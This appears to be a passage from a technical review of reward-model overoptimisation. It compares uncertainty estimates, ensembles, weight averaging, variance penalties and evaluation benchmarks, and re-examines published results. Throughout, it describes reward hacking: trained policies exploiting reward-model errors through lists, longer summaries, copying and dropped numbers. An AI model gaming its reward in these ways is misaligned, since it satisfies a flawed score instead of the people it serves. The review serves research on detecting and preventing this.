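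The Skywork backbones had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 100 to 400 times as many as were used to train the new heads. Much of the benefit attributed to initialisation may therefore come from the additional preference data. When the backbone is frozen, the head's uncertainty covers only the head's weights, so it leaves out any mistakes the backbone learned from those pairs.

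Average calibration differed little between methods. *RewardUQ* groups predictions by their probability and averages the gap between the predicted and observed preference rates. This average, the expected calibration error, was typically below 0.1. A similar error for the interval bounds was typically below 0.04, but it counts an error only when the observed rate falls outside the interval, so an interval from 0 to 1 would have no error. The interval widths depended on a chosen multiplier, which was 2 for the 20 heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The multiplier affects how many predictions count as confident.

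### Calibrated on average, overconfident at the top

Good calibration over a test set does not carry over to selected answers. In the simplest case, true quality and the reward model's error are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, and the model's uncertainty estimate u is correctly 1 for every answer. The interval from score − 2u to score + 2u then contains the true quality of 95% of all answers. But best-of-N favours answers with large positive errors. The winner of 256 samples has an average score of 4.0, half of which is error, so on average its true quality is at the interval's lower edge.

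| N | Winners whose true quality lies within score ± 2u |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 82% |
| 64 | 67% |
| 256 | 50% |

The reward model's uncertainty is correct here, but selection alone makes a 95% interval miss the true quality half the time. A developer who knew how true quality was distributed could fix this by halving every score and narrowing the intervals to match. The corrected intervals would hold for any N, but best-of-N would return the same answers because halving the scores doesn't change their order.

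The same is true of any recalibration that only stretches or compresses whole-answer scores. It can remove all average calibration error without changing which answers are chosen. To improve selection, the uncertainty has to be higher for overrated answers than for equally high-scoring answers that deserve their scores. The direct test is therefore whether u predicts error among the highest-scoring answers to a prompt. Gleave and Irving and *RewardUQ* both used ordinary test pairs, so neither ran that test.

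### A Bayesian adapter in best-of-N

Yang and colleagues tested their Bayesian adapter under strong selection, using up to 12,500 answers per prompt and a 70-million-parameter reward model. Their simulation was much the same as the one Coste and colleagues used.

With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as N grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance gave clearly better gold scores, and the variance did slightly better at lower KL. The penalty on the selected answers grew with N, as expected if stronger selection picks less familiar answers. An ensemble of ordinary reward models beat the single one by a wide margin, and adding the Bayesian penalty to the ensemble improved it further.

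Their ensemble formula divides the average variance by the number of members, which assumes that the members' errors are independent. If five members' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the mean would be three times what the formula gives. Tuning the penalty's weight can correct this underestimate on average, but not for answers where the members' errors are more correlated than usual.

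Yang and colleagues plotted the gains without tabulating them. Their results show that the penalty helped a very small reward model when evaluated against one gold model. They did not measure calibration, so the results do not show how closely the estimated variance matched the actual error on the selected answers.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

An uncertainty estimate need not come from the reward model's own weights. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small second network to reproduce the features in one of the reward model's hidden layers, using ordinary answers from the language model. The network should reproduce familiar answers well and unusual ones badly, so its squared error serves as the uncertainty:

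adjusted score = score − λ × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Llama 3.2 3B generated N answers per question, with N up to 512, and an OpenAssistant reward model scored them. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The table shows the share of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
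|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the other two benchmarks, choosing answers by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The reward model was so unreliable there that giving its score any weight led to worse choices. These results support avoiding unusual answers, but they are weaker evidence that the penalty estimates the reward model's error.

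Yu and colleagues also looked at individual answers, which comes closer to testing the uncertainty at the top of the ranking. In one example, a wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by score but fell to 996th after the penalty. It was long and lacked the required final line with the answer in a set format. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from detecting the wrong format, which a simple rule could do.

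Versions of the second network with the reward model's full architecture reproduced the features with about half the error of the lightweight versions, but their accuracy at N = 512 was lower, at 78 to 80% compared with 81 to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that is too capable also reproduces the features of unusual answers. The size of a network's error therefore depends on its capacity and has no fixed relation to how far a score is from the truth.

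### Calibration and selection in BayesianPRM

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* measured both calibration and selection. Its method, BayesianPRM, puts 20 heads on an 8-billion-parameter backbone. Each head predicts the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A small network weights the heads by how reliable they seem for that solution, and the method then multiplies each head's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is that head's prediction. If two equally weighted heads predict 0.9 and 0.8, the lower one gets 88% of the weight and the combined prediction is 0.81.

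The shift towards low predictions addresses another source of error. A strong language model often produces the training labels, so the reward model learns how likely the strong model is to finish a solution. When a weaker model writes the solutions, those predictions are too high, no matter how much data the reward model was trained on.

The table shows averages over four multimodal benchmarks. BetaPRM and DreamPRM are earlier process reward models. The last row shows a version of BayesianPRM that learned its head weights from labels produced by the language model under test.

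| Reward model | Expected calibration error | Right answers, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one head | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| DreamPRM | 0.286 | 55.6% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 56.5% |
| BayesianPRM, matched labels | 0.126 | 56.8% |

BayesianPRM had the best calibration and selected the most accurate answers, but otherwise calibration and accuracy were only loosely related. BetaPRM and DreamPRM were worse calibrated than the standard model but selected slightly better answers. Matched labels cut BayesianPRM's calibration error by a third but added only 0.3 points of accuracy. BayesianPRM's accuracy was higher than the standard model's by 1.5 points on average across the four benchmarks and by 3.3 points on MathVision. Training seeds alone are unlikely to explain this lead, since each model's MathVision results had a standard deviation of less than 0.8 points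 between seeds. The accuracy gaps between BetaPRM and DreamPRM, and between the two versions of BayesianPRM, are too small to rank either pair.

Plain averaging of the heads reached 55.4%, so most of BayesianPRM's gain over the standard model came from how it weighted them. Removing the reliability weights lowered the score by about 0.6 points, and removing the shift towards low predictions lowered it by about 0.8. Increasing the number of heads from 20 to 100 added only 0.1 points.

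The calibration errors were measured on the steps of one sampled solution per question, before any selection, so they do not cover the solutions picked by best-of-16, where overestimates should be most common.

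## Reinforcement learning against different reward model designs

Reinforcement learning can make rare kinds of answer common, so a reward model used for training also has to score answers that the original model would almost never give.

Suppose one answer in a million contains an odd phrase that adds 3 points to its score, and all other answers score the same. A pool of 256 answers has about one chance in 3,900 of containing the phrase. If reinforcement learning reaches the optimum of score − β × KL with β = 0.2, it makes such answers e^15, or about 3.3 million, times more likely relative to the rest. About 77% of the trained model's answers then contain the phrase. Training can get there gradually because each step samples from the current model, so as one kind of unusual answer becomes common, stranger ones become likely enough to be sampled. A reward model can therefore do well on every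 fixed pool and still fail in training.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested reward model ensembles under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with the article. For TL;DR and dialogue, the reward models learned from human preferences.

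The team pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on TL;DR and 69.2% on dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when one reward model selected the best of several summaries, the others gave that summary lower scores than the selecting model did. The table gives average scores for the selected summary for the 3-billion-parameter models.

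| Summaries to choose from | Model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

With 64 summaries, reward models with different pretraining confirmed 76% of the gain, while those with the same pretraining confirmed 89%. Models with the same pretraining therefore share many mistakes, and comparing them reveals less than half of the inflation found by comparing models with different pretraining. Two models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models with the same pretraining, and larger reward models did not close the gap.

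On TL;DR, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank the trained model's summaries as reinforcement learning went on. The disagreement grew most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models differed in pretraining.

### Ensembles that differ by pretraining or fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five from these models. Some ensembles combined models from five different pretraining runs, while others combined models from a single pretraining run that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. The table shows how often this larger model gave a higher score to the answer chosen by the ensemble's mean score than to an answer from the language model without selection.

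| Task and reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best-of-64, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, best-of-64, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, best-of-64, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

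Varying the pretraining seed roughly doubled the benefit of an ensemble on TL;DR. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds did about as well on that task as a single 3-billion-parameter model, which is similar in total size. Averaging the models' scores usually worked at least as well as taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement, unlike in Coste and colleagues' simulations with randomly reversed labels.

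Reinforcement learning produced much larger differences. For each strength of the KL penalty, the researchers trained a separate language model until it roughly converged. These are the judge's scores for dialogue with 220-million-parameter reward models, again using the mean of each ensemble.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
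| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At the strongest of these penalties, the designs perform nearly the same, so a developer who tested only that setting would see little reason to use an ensemble. At the weakest, whether training ends well or badly depends on the design. Training against even the best ensemble led to overoptimisation, though performance started to decline later and fell less.

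A larger backbone helped more than an ensemble of small models. A single 3-billion-parameter reward model reached 2.32 at a weight of 0.025, but only 2.25 at 0.01. Ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models were still improving at 0.01, reaching 2.56 with different fine-tuning seeds and 2.65 with different pretraining seeds. Size and ensembling therefore both extended the range in which training was useful.

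The T5 judge's scores may be too high for all these designs, because it was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, to compare answers. Ensembles still beat single models in these comparisons, but the comparisons also showed declines in quality during reinforcement learning that the T5 judge's scores had not shown.

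### Mistakes that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in style that their best ensembles had failed to prevent, and found five:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage copied from the Reddit post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries left out more of the numbers in the article.

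Every member of the ensemble rewarded the last four changes, and three of the five rewarded lists as strongly as the ensemble did. Writing less is an easy way to avoid factual errors, which may explain why ensembles of either kind helped little on the news task.

The lists show why test pairs can miss such a fault. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. A reward model that overrates lists therefore loses little accuracy on such data, but reinforcement learning can exploit the mistake on every prompt. However, a list isn't always a worse answer, and the researchers measured how much the style changed, not how much it harmed users.

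Their explanation is that training moves answers far from the preference data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so there is little disagreement to penalise.

### Averaging weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of the ensemble members into one network, which avoids running every member during training. If the members have similar weights, the score changes almost linearly between them, so the averaged network gives roughly the mean of their scores. The members need to start from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning from a shared start normally keeps matching units in the same positions. Averaging can fail if the positions differ. Suppose two small networks both compute correctness minus rudeness. In network A, hidden unit 1 measures correctness, unit 2 measures rudeness, and the output weights are +1 and −1. Network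 B has the same units in the opposite order, with output weights −1 and +1. Averaging them gives two identical units with output weights of 0, so every answer scores 0.

The fine-tuning runs still have to differ, or averaging would change nothing. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate. They also started some runs from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised training.

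Weight averaging may also suppress accidental patterns better than score averaging does. In a simplified model where each run learns a given feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature count in proportion to p. Averaging the weights makes it count in proportion to p², because the feature has to be present in both the averaged backbone and the averaged head. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts 0.81 instead of 0.9, and one that 20% of runs learn counts 0.04 instead of 0.2. A feature that every run learns counts fully under both methods. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too.

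In a test of WARM on TL;DR summaries, PaLM-L, a large language model, supplied the preference labels. The policy trained with six averaged reward models beat the original language model in 99.8% of comparisons after 3,500 steps. It also won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. PaLM-L also judged these comparisons, so the win rates measure how well the policy satisfied PaLM-L's preferences, including any biases.

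A separate, larger reward model with different pretraining scored the results as a second check. Averaging the weights of more models improved these scores and delayed their eventual collapse, in runs plotted up to a KL of about 1,000. Averaging the weights of two models also worked better than averaging the scores of two models. This is the fairest comparison because Ramé and colleagues did not train policies with larger score ensembles. Going from six weight-averaged models to ten delayed reward hacking further but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate.

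Averaging two reward models raised accuracy on summaries from new language models by less than one percentage point. The much larger difference in training would have been hard to predict from such a small gain on a benchmark.

WARM can't combine reward models from separate pretraining runs, which is how Eisenstein and colleagues built their best ensembles. It also returns a single score, so there is no disagreement between reward models to penalise.

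### Penalties for uncertain answers

*RewardUQ* excludes policy training to isolate the quality of uncertainty estimates from the many other factors that affect PPO. Evidence on trained policies comes from separate experiments with different judges.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, used the variance across ten linear heads on a frozen Gemma 2B backbone. Instead of lowering an uncertain answer's score, they made it more costly to change that answer's probability:

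training reward = score − β × σ × log(new probability / old probability)

Here σ is the standard deviation across heads. If β is 0.5 and training has tripled an answer's probability, the penalty is 0.27 when σ is 0.5 and 1.10 when σ is 2. The penalty becomes a bonus when training makes an answer less likely, so the method keeps uncertain answers near their original probability.

Their theory uses the variance σ² instead of σ and gives the optimal probability as proportional to old probability × e^(score/(βσ²)). This formula can't be exact. Bradley-Terry training determines scores only up to an added constant, but adding 10 to every score would change the formula's result whenever the variances differ between responses. The correct solution first subtracts a constant from every score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one.

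They trained 80 GPT-2 policies to continue film reviews by up to ten tokens, 40 with this penalty and 40 with ordinary PPO. They tuned β so that both groups ended at the same KL divergence from the original model. FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored the results.

| Policy | Average score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.060 |
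| Variance-aware PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The penalty made the outcomes more consistent but removed four fifths of the improvement, leaving the average barely above the original model's 0.19. Although Banerjee and Gopalan describe the variance-aware policies as less risky, about 39% of them would fall below 0.19 if the averages follow a Gaussian distribution, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones.

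A larger follow-up, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, reports a better result for variance-aware training in the same kind of GPT-2 experiment. With 80 policies per method, the variance-aware policies averaged 0.34 and the ordinary ones 0.31, a difference within the noise. However, 5% of the variance-aware policies did worse than the original model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The follow-up weighted the penalty by σ² instead of σ, but it is unclear whether this explains the better result.

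The follow-up also trained Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, using Gemini and DeepSeek models as judges. Each judge gave a score interval for each answer. Training used a random value from the interval, and evaluation used its midpoint. This setup tests whether a policy copes with random noise, but it can't detect a policy that exploits the judge's mistakes, because the same judge defines true quality. The two methods' average results were again practically equal.

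The paper reports a significantly lower risk of ending below the original model in all seven combinations of language model and judge. Repeating the stated test with 80 policies per method gives a significant difference in only four of them. In two of the other three, the risk was 24% against 29%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A different approach penalises only answers above a set level of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter reward model a head that predicts a mean and a variance for each of several qualities that people had rated. They used the sum of the variances as the measure of uncertainty. They compared three versions of the head on RewardBench, starting from two existing reward models.

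| Head | Starting from Skywork | Starting from FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| No variance | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| Variance, trained to match sampled scores to ratings | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| Variance, trained by maximum likelihood | 91.7% | 87.6% |

The maximum-likelihood head was the least accurate, but its variances were more informative, so Lou and colleagues used it for training policies. Choosing the most accurate head would have given worse uncertainty estimates.

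They then ran PPO with the OpenRLHF toolkit, mostly at its default settings, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. Without a penalty, the trained model won 60.2% of comparisons. Penalising uncertain answers raised the win rate at all three reported thresholds. The loosest threshold, 50, worked best because stricter ones left too few answers to learn from.

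Lou and colleagues found a similar benefit in iterative DPO, where the language model repeatedly writes new answers, the reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the resulting pairs. Training on every pair could make the language model worse. Training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better language model than using a reward model chosen to suit it. The uncertainty estimates helped even though a predicted variance mainly describes scatter in the ratings. In a separate check, the head predicted larger variances on arithmetic, which they used as an example of unfamiliar material.

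### Answers whose advantage could change sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, introduced a method that needs only one reward model. It applies to training that samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. A scoring error therefore does the most damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average.

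For a linear head, the smallest change in the head's weights that would move an answer to the other side is

radius = |score − group average| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average features

The method then multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, the first with features at a distance of 2 and the second at 10. Their radii are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training makes the second answer less likely despite its above-average score. The researchers set ε so that a chosen share of answers, from 10% to 50%, gets a negative multiplier.

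They compared this with ordinary training and with a three-model ensemble that subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The table shows how often a gold model rated the final answers above reference answers.

| Task and language model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble with penalty | Sign-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
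| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The penalised ensemble did worse than ordinary training in all four TL;DR settings and better in both AlpacaFarm settings. Its members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, but an ensemble of three full-sized members did no better with Pythia 1B (5.9%). One summary from an ensemble-trained Pythia 1B model repeated the word "help" 12 times.

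The large gain for Pythia 1B depends on when training stops. Ordinary training peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while the sign-robust method peaked at 62.1%. Ordinary training reached its peak gold score at a KL of about 100. The sign-robust method's main advantage was therefore that it sustained the improvement, which matters because a developer without a gold model can't easily tell when to stop.

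A simpler rule that uses only the distance between an answer's score and the group average, without the answer's features, gave 54.3%. Most of the gain therefore comes from discounting near-ties. Estimating how sensitive each answer is to the head's weights adds about six points.

The reward model's accuracy on the language model's own answers fell during ordinary training and averaged 53%, compared with 63% for the sign-robust method. The result of ordinary training rose to 57.6% in a single run that retrained the reward model as the language model changed, a gain nearly as large as the sign-robust method's. With a very weak KL penalty, however, the gold score collapsed under both ordinary and sign-robust training.

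Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's win rates on the evaluation prompts, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. An unrelated judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave the sign-robust method a lower win rate for Pythia 1B (43.7%) than the gold model did, but ranked the methods in the same order.

### Cautious training before reinforcement learning

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that reward hacking got worse when reinforcement learning started from a language model that had stayed closer to its original behaviour. They first trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the model closer to the original. They then continued with reinforcement learning on the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and measured true quality as accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems.

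The paper's measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward score, relative to its starting value, exceeded relative accuracy. It rose from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. The reward models also disagreed more about answers from the more cautious models.

The evidence is too weak to support the paradox. Three unrelated figures would fall in this order one time in six, so the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level can't be right. The later training also used a stronger KL penalty at higher β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting point. For most of the training, accuracy was ahead of the reward score, the reverse of reward hacking. In the least cautious run, the gap reached −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was measured as zero and the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

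Sahoo and colleagues' proposed mechanism is that cautious training makes answers less varied, but the three models had nearly identical entropy, a measure of that variety. Their proposition also states that entropy falls as β rises, while the derivation in their appendix concludes that it rises. All three runs used the same ensemble, so the experiment can't show whether an ensemble works better than a single reward model.

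### DeepSeek's experience at scale

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used fixed rules instead of a neural reward model to reward R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in January 2025, during training. The rules checked the model's final answers and their format. The company wrote that it avoided neural reward models because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra computation and complicates the process.

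Such rules can't grade open-ended requests, so DeepSeek used preference-based reward models for R1, the version intended for general use. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, after finding that longer training on their scores could lead to reward hacking.

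## How to measure reliability under strong selection

DeepSeek learned how long it could safely train on its reward models' scores by running the training. A developer comparing several designs can rarely do that for each one, so researchers have looked for measurements that need less compute and predict the result. They typically measure a set of reward models, optimise against each one, and correlate the measurements with the quality of the resulting answers.

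### Accuracy and best-of-N

The largest of these studies supports average accuracy as a measure. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused requests from real users. On most prompts the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. They then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual recall and other skills. A reward model's score on *REWARDBENCH 2* correlated at 0.87 with its average best-of-16 result.

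*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) simulated reward models of different quality by flipping different shares of the training labels. It found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the outcome of optimisation, and models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different outcomes.

The two findings are compatible because a correlation depends on how much the reward models differ, and the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.87 over the whole set drops to about 0.33 among reward models whose benchmark scores vary only a fifth as much. Accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models but much less useful for choosing between two designs that differ by a couple of points. The 0.87 was also measured with only sixteen candidates, which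 is light selection, so it is weak evidence about best-of-256.

### Accuracy and human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes to evaluate language models trained with different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each of nine well-known reward models labelled its highest-scoring answer as preferred and an answer from a random rank as rejected. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the language model on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

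The trained models' ratings ran from 1,172 to 1,216, with 95% intervals of about 10 points either way. The original model was rated 1,178, so four of the nine reward models, including Nemotron-340B, the largest, brought no improvement. InternLM2-7B, which did badly on Python in Gui and colleagues' audit, produced a model rated 1,204, while the 20-billion-parameter version produced one rated 1,173.

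Plain accuracy on human-labelled pairs predicted the votes best, and the benchmark as a whole reached a correlation of 0.77 with them. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 whole language models, instead of individual answers, had almost no correlation with the votes, and the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. Frick and colleagues also measured best-of-N curves up to N = 32, but their height predicted the votes less well than accuracy did. They point out that DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which gives the language model little chance to exploit a reward model, and that the curves might matter more for methods that give it more chance.

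Scoring each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average over categories raised the correlation for nearly every measure, to 0.80 for accuracy. This makes sense if training can exploit a weakness in any one category. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlations are probably inflated.

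### Reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy predicted the language model's performance much less well with PPO than with best-of-N. They used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model against each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but every reward model that suited the language model and had a benchmark score between 49.8 and 68.5 brought it to roughly the DPO level.

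How closely a reward model matched the PPO training setup mattered more than its accuracy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the language model because they came from a different line of post-trained models. A reward model also did worse when the prompts in its preference data were unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished one.

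They also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run. This measures peak quality but not any later decline, so two reward models could look equal even if quality collapsed soon after the peak with one of them.

The spread of the scores matters too. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin, Wang and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), that the variance of a reward model's scores across the language model's answers to a prompt affects the result of RLHF in addition to accuracy. A case with two answers shows why. If the better answer has probability p and scores g higher than the other, the slope of the average score with respect to the better answer's log-odds is

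slope = p(1 − p)g

With p = 0.5, a reward gap of 2 gives a slope of 0.5, and a gap of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.025. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, but training on the second moves the language model only a twentieth as far per step. The total change is also smaller, because with a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(g/β), which is 55 for a gap of 2 and 1.2 for a gap of 0.1. Best-of-N would return the same answer with either reward model.

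Rescaling all scores in a batch during training removes a uniform difference in scale, but a reward model can still separate answers well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The variance of the scores also depends on the language model's answers, so a reward model can suit one language model and not another. High variance doesn't guarantee quality, since a few inflated scores also raise it.

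### Which answers to compare

Much of the disagreement about accuracy comes from the pairs on which researchers measure it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a test from the same mathematics problems. As their standard they used a measure of overoptimisation. With d the square root of the KL divergence, f(d) the fitted curve of true quality under best-of-N and g(d) the fitted curve of the reward model's score,

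γ = ∫ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫ f(d) dd

The integrals run from 0 to the largest d tested, which corresponds to N = 1,024. γ is 0 when the quality and score curves coincide. If quality follows d(0.8 − 0.2d) and the score follows d(0.8 − 0.1d), γ is 0.34. Computing γ for one reward model required scoring over 500,000 answers, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small test that would predict it. The table gives the share of the variation in γ across 14 reward models that each test explained (r²), with true quality measured as the share of correct answers.

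| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Counted as a success | r², MetaMATH 7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | Correct one scores higher | 0.82 | 0.60 |
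| 3 styles, GPT-4o | 3 styles, GPT-4o | Each of 9 pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from random models | Each of 9 pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from random models | Correct one beats all 9 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The top row shows the original RewardBench mathematics test, whose scores predict almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written versions 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without checking any mathematics. Drawing wrong answers from many models improved prediction far more than restyling one model's answers.

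The last two rows use the same answers and differ only in what counts as a success. Beating all nine wrong answers is a small best-of-N test, and it predicted overoptimisation better than the average over pairs did. This is some evidence for measuring the top of the ranking directly, though 14 reward models are too few to establish a difference of this size.

γ itself predicted the results of both best-of-64 and PPO, with r² above 0.7 for PPO. The agreement with best-of-64 on the same problems is partly built in, since γ comes from best-of-N on those problems. Kim and colleagues also warn against designing tests to match γ as closely as possible. One test that explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83%. The advice is sensible, but PPO covered at most ten reward models, so chance could easily produce that gap.

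### Tail excess and the budget cap

Gui and colleagues based their audit on tail excess. Like RETA, it averages the true quality of the top-scoring answers, but it subtracts the average μ of all answers to the prompt instead of dividing by it:

tail excess = (1/(1 − τ)) ∫ (Q(u) − μ) du, with u running from τ to 1

For the top eighth, τ is 0.875. A negative value means a random answer would be better than one from the top of the ranking.

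They used tail excess to set a limit on N, called a budget cap. For each reward model and task, they split the prompts into two halves and computed tail excess on one half from the top four of 32 answers. If it was positive, they left N at 32. If it was negative, they chose whichever of eight values of N from 1 to 32 had worked best on that half. They then tested on the other half whether the cap improved the answers, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. Testing on separate prompts matters because, on the data used to choose it, the best of eight settings nearly always looks like an improvement.

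Thirteen reward models, five tasks and two halves gave 130 tests, and the cap clearly helped in nine of them. Gui and colleagues then used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to assess how well various measures would have identified those nine in advance. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen test from the nine as riskier than a randomly chosen test from the other 121.

| Measure | AUC | 95% interval |
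|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Ordinary pairwise accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without grades | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The interval for the difference between tail excess and accuracy, −0.003 to 0.042, includes zero. Nine harmful and 121 harmless cases form 1,089 pairs, and the two measures differ on a net dozen of them. Tail excess also had higher average precision (0.825 against 0.747), a measure more sensitive to rare cases, but the interval for this difference, −0.015 to 0.215, includes zero too. The comparison may slightly favour tail excess, because only a negative tail excess triggers a cap, so if tail excess missed a harmful case, there would be no cap to reveal the harm.

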